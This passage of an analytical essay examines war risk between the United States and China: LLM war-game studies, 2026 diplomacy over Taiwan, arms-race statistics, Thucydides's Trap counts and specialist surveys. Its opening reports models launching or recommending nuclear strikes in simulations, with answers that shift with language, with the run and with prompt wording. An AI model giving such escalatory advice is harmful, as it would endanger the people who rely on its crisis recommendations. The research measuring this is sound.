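| Payne, with a deadline | A game with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, where a launch ensures victory | 93% to 100% of runs |

Payne admits that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. But the pattern fits the fear that players become reckless when their window of opportunity is closing.

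A model's choices can also vary with the language used and from one run to the next. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

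*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the newer studies that compared models with people. Six models and a group of American students received the same briefings and choices in four simulations, one of them about a crisis involving the United States, China and Taiwan. Across the four, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models still explained theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier war game about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

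These experiments can't show how a government would behave. A real leader must answer to generals, allies and voters, and can fear dying in a nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while Payne's models used them in nearly every game. Developers have released newer models since these experiments.

They do show a risk in using models for staff work. An official who asks a model once during a crisis may get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. The wording of the question can also change the answer. Telling DeepSeek's model that the state's survival was at stake, and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, raised its rate of nuclear threats and strikes by eight percentage points. A planner could include such details without meaning to influence the answer.

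### What Xi and Trump said in 2026

In May 2026 Xi warned Trump that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan badly. In September, at the White House, he asked the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. Washington usually says that it does not support independence. Business Standard's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* quotes a former White House official who said that China would use any change in that wording to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi "didn't talk about it too much".

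Xi told Trump at their November meeting in Shenzhen that the United States must keep "doing the right thing" to avoid "great turbulence". According to Chinese state media, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* describes this as the longstanding American position.

Trump has also held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress approved in January, and has called it "a very good negotiating chip". Biden had said he would defend the island, while Trump has urged Taiwan to do more to defend itself. The delay may keep China calm for now, but it may also lead Chinese leaders to doubt that the United States would fight.

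Xi's reported warnings were about independence and American support for Taiwan, and did not mention chips. At the Shenzhen meeting he also proposed more cooperation on AI, only days after Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. He may have reasons not to link Taiwan and chips in public. Still, if chips were now driving Beijing's policy on Taiwan, some sign of it would probably have appeared in a year with three summits.

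AI has changed the American position more. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. The case is strong at home, because a war would hurt American AI companies long before the Arizona plants could replace the lost supply. It is harder to make in Beijing, because making it there would also show Chinese leaders where the United States is most vulnerable. They would find it more persuasive if their own companies relied on the same factories, but American chip rules are reducing that reliance.

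## What do past rivalries and today's forecasts say about the odds of war?

Chip controls, Taiwan and the fear that one side will gain a permanent lead could each plausibly lead to war, but that does not make war likely. Political scientists have tried to estimate the risk by counting how often past arms races and power shifts ended in war, and American think tanks survey specialists about what they expect. The results range from a few per cent to three quarters, largely because researchers counted different things.

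### How often arms races have ended in war

Most of this research looks at militarised disputes, confrontations in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined whether both sides in 99 serious disputes between major powers had been arming quickly beforehand. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to estimate its growth rate before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both had expanded at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

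Critics found several faults in Wallace's study. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one country's spending grows 20% a year and the other's 1%, the product is 20, but if both grow 3%, it is only 9. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, the last year of the war. He never published his index, so nobody could check it.

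*Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl, 1983) repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 with a new index and different coding rules. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Diehl also found that almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them, but this is weaker evidence against a link between arms races and war than it seems, because about 85% of all the disputes had none either.

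Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by testing several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. Every combination linked arming to war, and removing the doubtful world war pairs changed little. The table shows one version of each researcher's results.

| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
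| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's threefold difference in risk is the best of the three estimates, because it rests on far more cases and is too large to be chance, while Diehl's difference could be chance. Nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race still did not become wars. But Sample found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years.

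### Did the arms cause the wars?

All three counts start with disputes, so they leave out any confrontation that an arms build-up prevented. This could make arming look dangerous even if it kept the peace. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals arm and another 100 do not, with these invented results:

| | Rivals that arm | Rivals that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 20 | 60 |
| Wars | 5 | 6 |
| Wars per dispute | 25% | 10% |
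| Wars per pair of rivals | 5% | 6% |

Arming appears to make war more than twice as likely if one looks only at disputes, yet the rivals that armed fought fewer wars.

*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) studied pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, including rivals that never came close to fighting, and identified arms races separately from disputes. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if arms races deterred conflict.

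The other difficulty is that states arm when they already expect a war, as Britain did in the 1930s. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) answered Sample by asking whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be indirect if arms races caused new disputes that led to war, and spurious if old hostility caused both the arming and the fighting.

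Some evidence suggests that the link between arming and war is not spurious. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) controlled for what the states were fighting about, how often they had clashed before, how heavily military spending weighed on them and how evenly matched they were, and still found that arming went with a much higher chance of war. Gibler and colleagues also found the link, using a statistical model designed to separate the causes of disputes from the causes of wars.

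But these methods can remove only the hostility that researchers can measure. A leader who privately expects a war in two years will order weapons now, and spending figures don't record the reason. The true effect of arming is therefore probably smaller than threefold, but nobody knows by how much.

### Does the pattern hold for nuclear powers and AI?

The wars that make up the pattern are mostly old. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the test to smaller states and found that mutual build-ups raised the danger in disputes between two major states or two minor ones. After the Second World War, however, there was no pattern of escalation among major states.

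Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in the same period, such as greater wealth, faster communication between leaders, and satellites that show each side what the other has built. Major states have also fought so few wars with each other since 1945 that a weak effect of arms races would be nearly impossible to detect. The finding is good evidence that such wars have become rare, but weaker evidence that arms races between nuclear powers are harmless.

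Sample also found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances, and for Beijing, Taiwan is a territorial dispute. But mutual build-ups made no difference to the risk of escalation when a major state faced a minor one. If that holds here, an arms race between China and the United States should worry people more than one between China and Taiwan.

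AI doesn't fit well into any of these counts, because researchers define an arms race by growth in military budgets. They would count spending on a new class of warship but not private investment in American AI. The statistics therefore apply to the two countries' armed forces and their AI weapons, and only by analogy to competition between AI developers.

### Twelve wars in 16 power shifts

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He named it after the ancient Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. His *Thucydides's Trap Case File* at the Belfer Center lists 16 such cases since the late 15th century, 12 of which ended in war.

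Some of the cases resemble a security dilemma. In the 1620s the Holy Roman Emperor was the strongest ruler in central Europe, and his general planned a Baltic navy partly because he feared Sweden. Sweden's king, Gustavus Adolphus, took the plan as proof of a threat and invaded in 1630. In one of the four peaceful cases, Spain and Portugal came close to war over newly discovered lands but agreed in 1494 to divide the lands along a line. Spain had just finished a long war, Portugal could not afford another, and the pope could threaten both kings with excommunication.

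The project tried to include every case, not just a sample. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers followed standard histories and used one of them to settle disagreements. To count as a war, a conflict had to kill at least 1,000 people a year. The researchers set no such threshold for a rising power because there is no agreed measure of national power. According to the project, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so most wars have had other causes.

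Without a clear threshold, Allison's list depends on judgement. In the review *Destined for War* (2017), MacDougall, a professor at the US National War College, points out that Allison counted 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014 and 12 in 16 from 2015. One peaceful case also replaced another between 2015 and the publication of Allison's book in 2017. MacDougall adds that the peaceful cases support opposite lessons. Britain repeatedly gave way to the United States in disputes, while the United States opposed the Soviet Union by every means short of direct attack.

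*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) reports that the Harvard project was considering 14 more cases, seven of which ended in war. Adding them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases. Among the cases since the middle of the 20th century, only one in seven ended in war. Hanania also objects that Allison picked countries that were already rivals, which is like watching the most aggressive people in a bar to learn how often strangers fight. The objection is fair if the question is whether China's growth had to lead to rivalry, but it matters less now that the two countries plainly are rivals.

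Allison agrees that there are too few cases to establish statistical laws. But he also wrote in The Atlantic that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China was "more likely than not". That estimate relies on the kind of statistical inference he agrees the cases can't support.

A replication by students and faculty at NYU found 21 cases. They dropped three that they thought were mainly about religion or royal succession, and 12 of the remaining 18 ended in war. The two cases they placed in the present international order, with nuclear weapons and close trade, both stayed peaceful.

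Rivalries like this can last for decades, so these shares are not the chance of war in the next few years. The last column of the table assumes that each rivalry lasted 40 years, with the same risk of war every year.

| Count | Wars | Share | Implied chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison | 12 of 16 | 75% | 29% |
| Allison plus the 14 candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% | 22% |
| NYU | 12 of 18 | 67% | 24% |
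| Cases since the mid-20th century | 1 of 7 | 14% | 4% |

The last row is the most relevant but the least certain, because one war in seven cases is consistent with a true share of cases ending in war anywhere from under 1% to more than half.

Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, thinks alliances are a more direct cause of great-power wars than power shifts are, including the war between Athens and Sparta. Trump has weakened American alliances and China avoids binding military ones, so Wan expects war to be less likely, other things being equal. That is plausible for a war that draws in both great powers. But if China doubted that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid, it would see less risk in attacking the island.

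### What specialists expect

Surveys can take account of conditions particular to 2026, which history leaves out. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in November and December 2025. Seventy per cent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. The share who strongly agreed rose from 15% to 21%.

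In one survey, more than 40% of respondents expected another world war, defined as a war between great powers on several fronts, within the decade. Of these, 43%, or roughly one in six of all respondents, thought it would probably start in Taiwan or the East or South China Sea.

A headline of 70% is the share of specialists who called an attack likely, which is easy to misread as a 70% chance of an attack. If 70 specialists each put the chance at 55% and another 30 put it at 30%, 70% of them would call an attack likely, but their average estimate would be 47.5%. The trend in the answers over three years is more informative than their level, though the mix of respondents may also have changed.

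The same respondents did worse on a question that is easier to check. Most expected China to have the largest economy by 2036. According to a comment published with the results, this is very likely wrong, since at 2025 growth rates China would not overtake the United States until 2041.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) ranks conflicts by how likely they are in the coming year and how much they would affect American interests. The specialists surveyed gave at least an even chance that a severe crisis between China and Taiwan, one that could draw in the United States, would occur in 2026. Such a crisis is far short of an invasion.

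UDN's *美智庫連9年評台海危機第一級風險！對美利益影響高 專家首度提建議* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US think tank's survey sent to about 15,000 officials and specialists in November 2025. Of these, 620 replied, and people worried about a conflict may have been more willing to answer. Respondents rated the likelihood of a Taiwan crisis as moderate and that of fighting in the South China Sea as low. Taiwan was in the top tier of risks for the ninth year in a row.

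This scale seems to overstate the risk. Specialists gave 28 of the 30 conflicts on the list at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. If those estimates were accurate, about 14 or more of the conflicts should have happened by the end of 2026. By early December, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, and there had been no war over Taiwan.

Neither set of results separates AI from the other causes of war. Aylward and colleagues report where respondents thought a world war would start, but not what they thought would cause it. The Council on Foreign Relations listed an AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure and a Taiwan crisis as separate dangers. A respondent who feared a war over chips could only have recorded it as a war over Taiwan.

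War games, such as the one about an AI race that Katzke and Futerman cite, deal with causes more directly, but they are a poor way to measure odds. A commentator on the Atlantic Council's survey describes an exercise in which fighting over Taiwan or Korea could grow into a wider war, possibly a nuclear one. Designers start such games from a crisis or a close race because a quiet decade would teach the players little. Even if half the games that began with a severe crisis ended in war, and the chance of such a crisis in a given decade was 10%, the chance of war in that decade would be only 5%.

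### A worked estimate

Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of how much the technology rivalry might add to the risk of war between the United States and China. The calculation needs a starting risk and a factor by which the rivalry changes it.

The table starts from three estimates of the risk of war over ten years: 1% for someone who thinks nuclear weapons have almost ruled it out, 4% based on the recent power shifts, and 29% based on Allison's full list. It then adjusts each estimate for the effect of the rivalry. The disputes Sample studied were 3.2 times as likely to become wars after an arms race, but states also arm when they expect to fight. If the arming caused only a quarter of that increase, the yearly risk would rise by about half. The rivalry might also lower the risk, if mutual dependence on chips and minerals makes both governments more careful, so the table includes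 a cut of one fifth.

| Ten-year risk without the rivalry | Yearly risk falls by a fifth | Yearly risk rises by half | Yearly risk is 3.2 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 29% | 24% | 40% | 67% |

In the middle row, raising the risk of war by half adds about two percentage points, or one extra war in every 50 decades like this one. Two people who agree on the effect of the rivalry could still give estimates that differ by far more than that if they start from different rows.

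The historical starting risks already include rivals that raced in technology, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, so multiplying them counts part of the effect twice and pushes the estimate up. But Sample's factor covers only what happens once a dispute has begun, so if the chip controls also cause more disputes, the rivalry adds more risk than the table shows.

The table also spreads the risk evenly over ten years. If one government believed that a lead in AI was about to become permanent, most of the risk might fall within a year or two, and a factor based on old military budgets could be much too low for those years.
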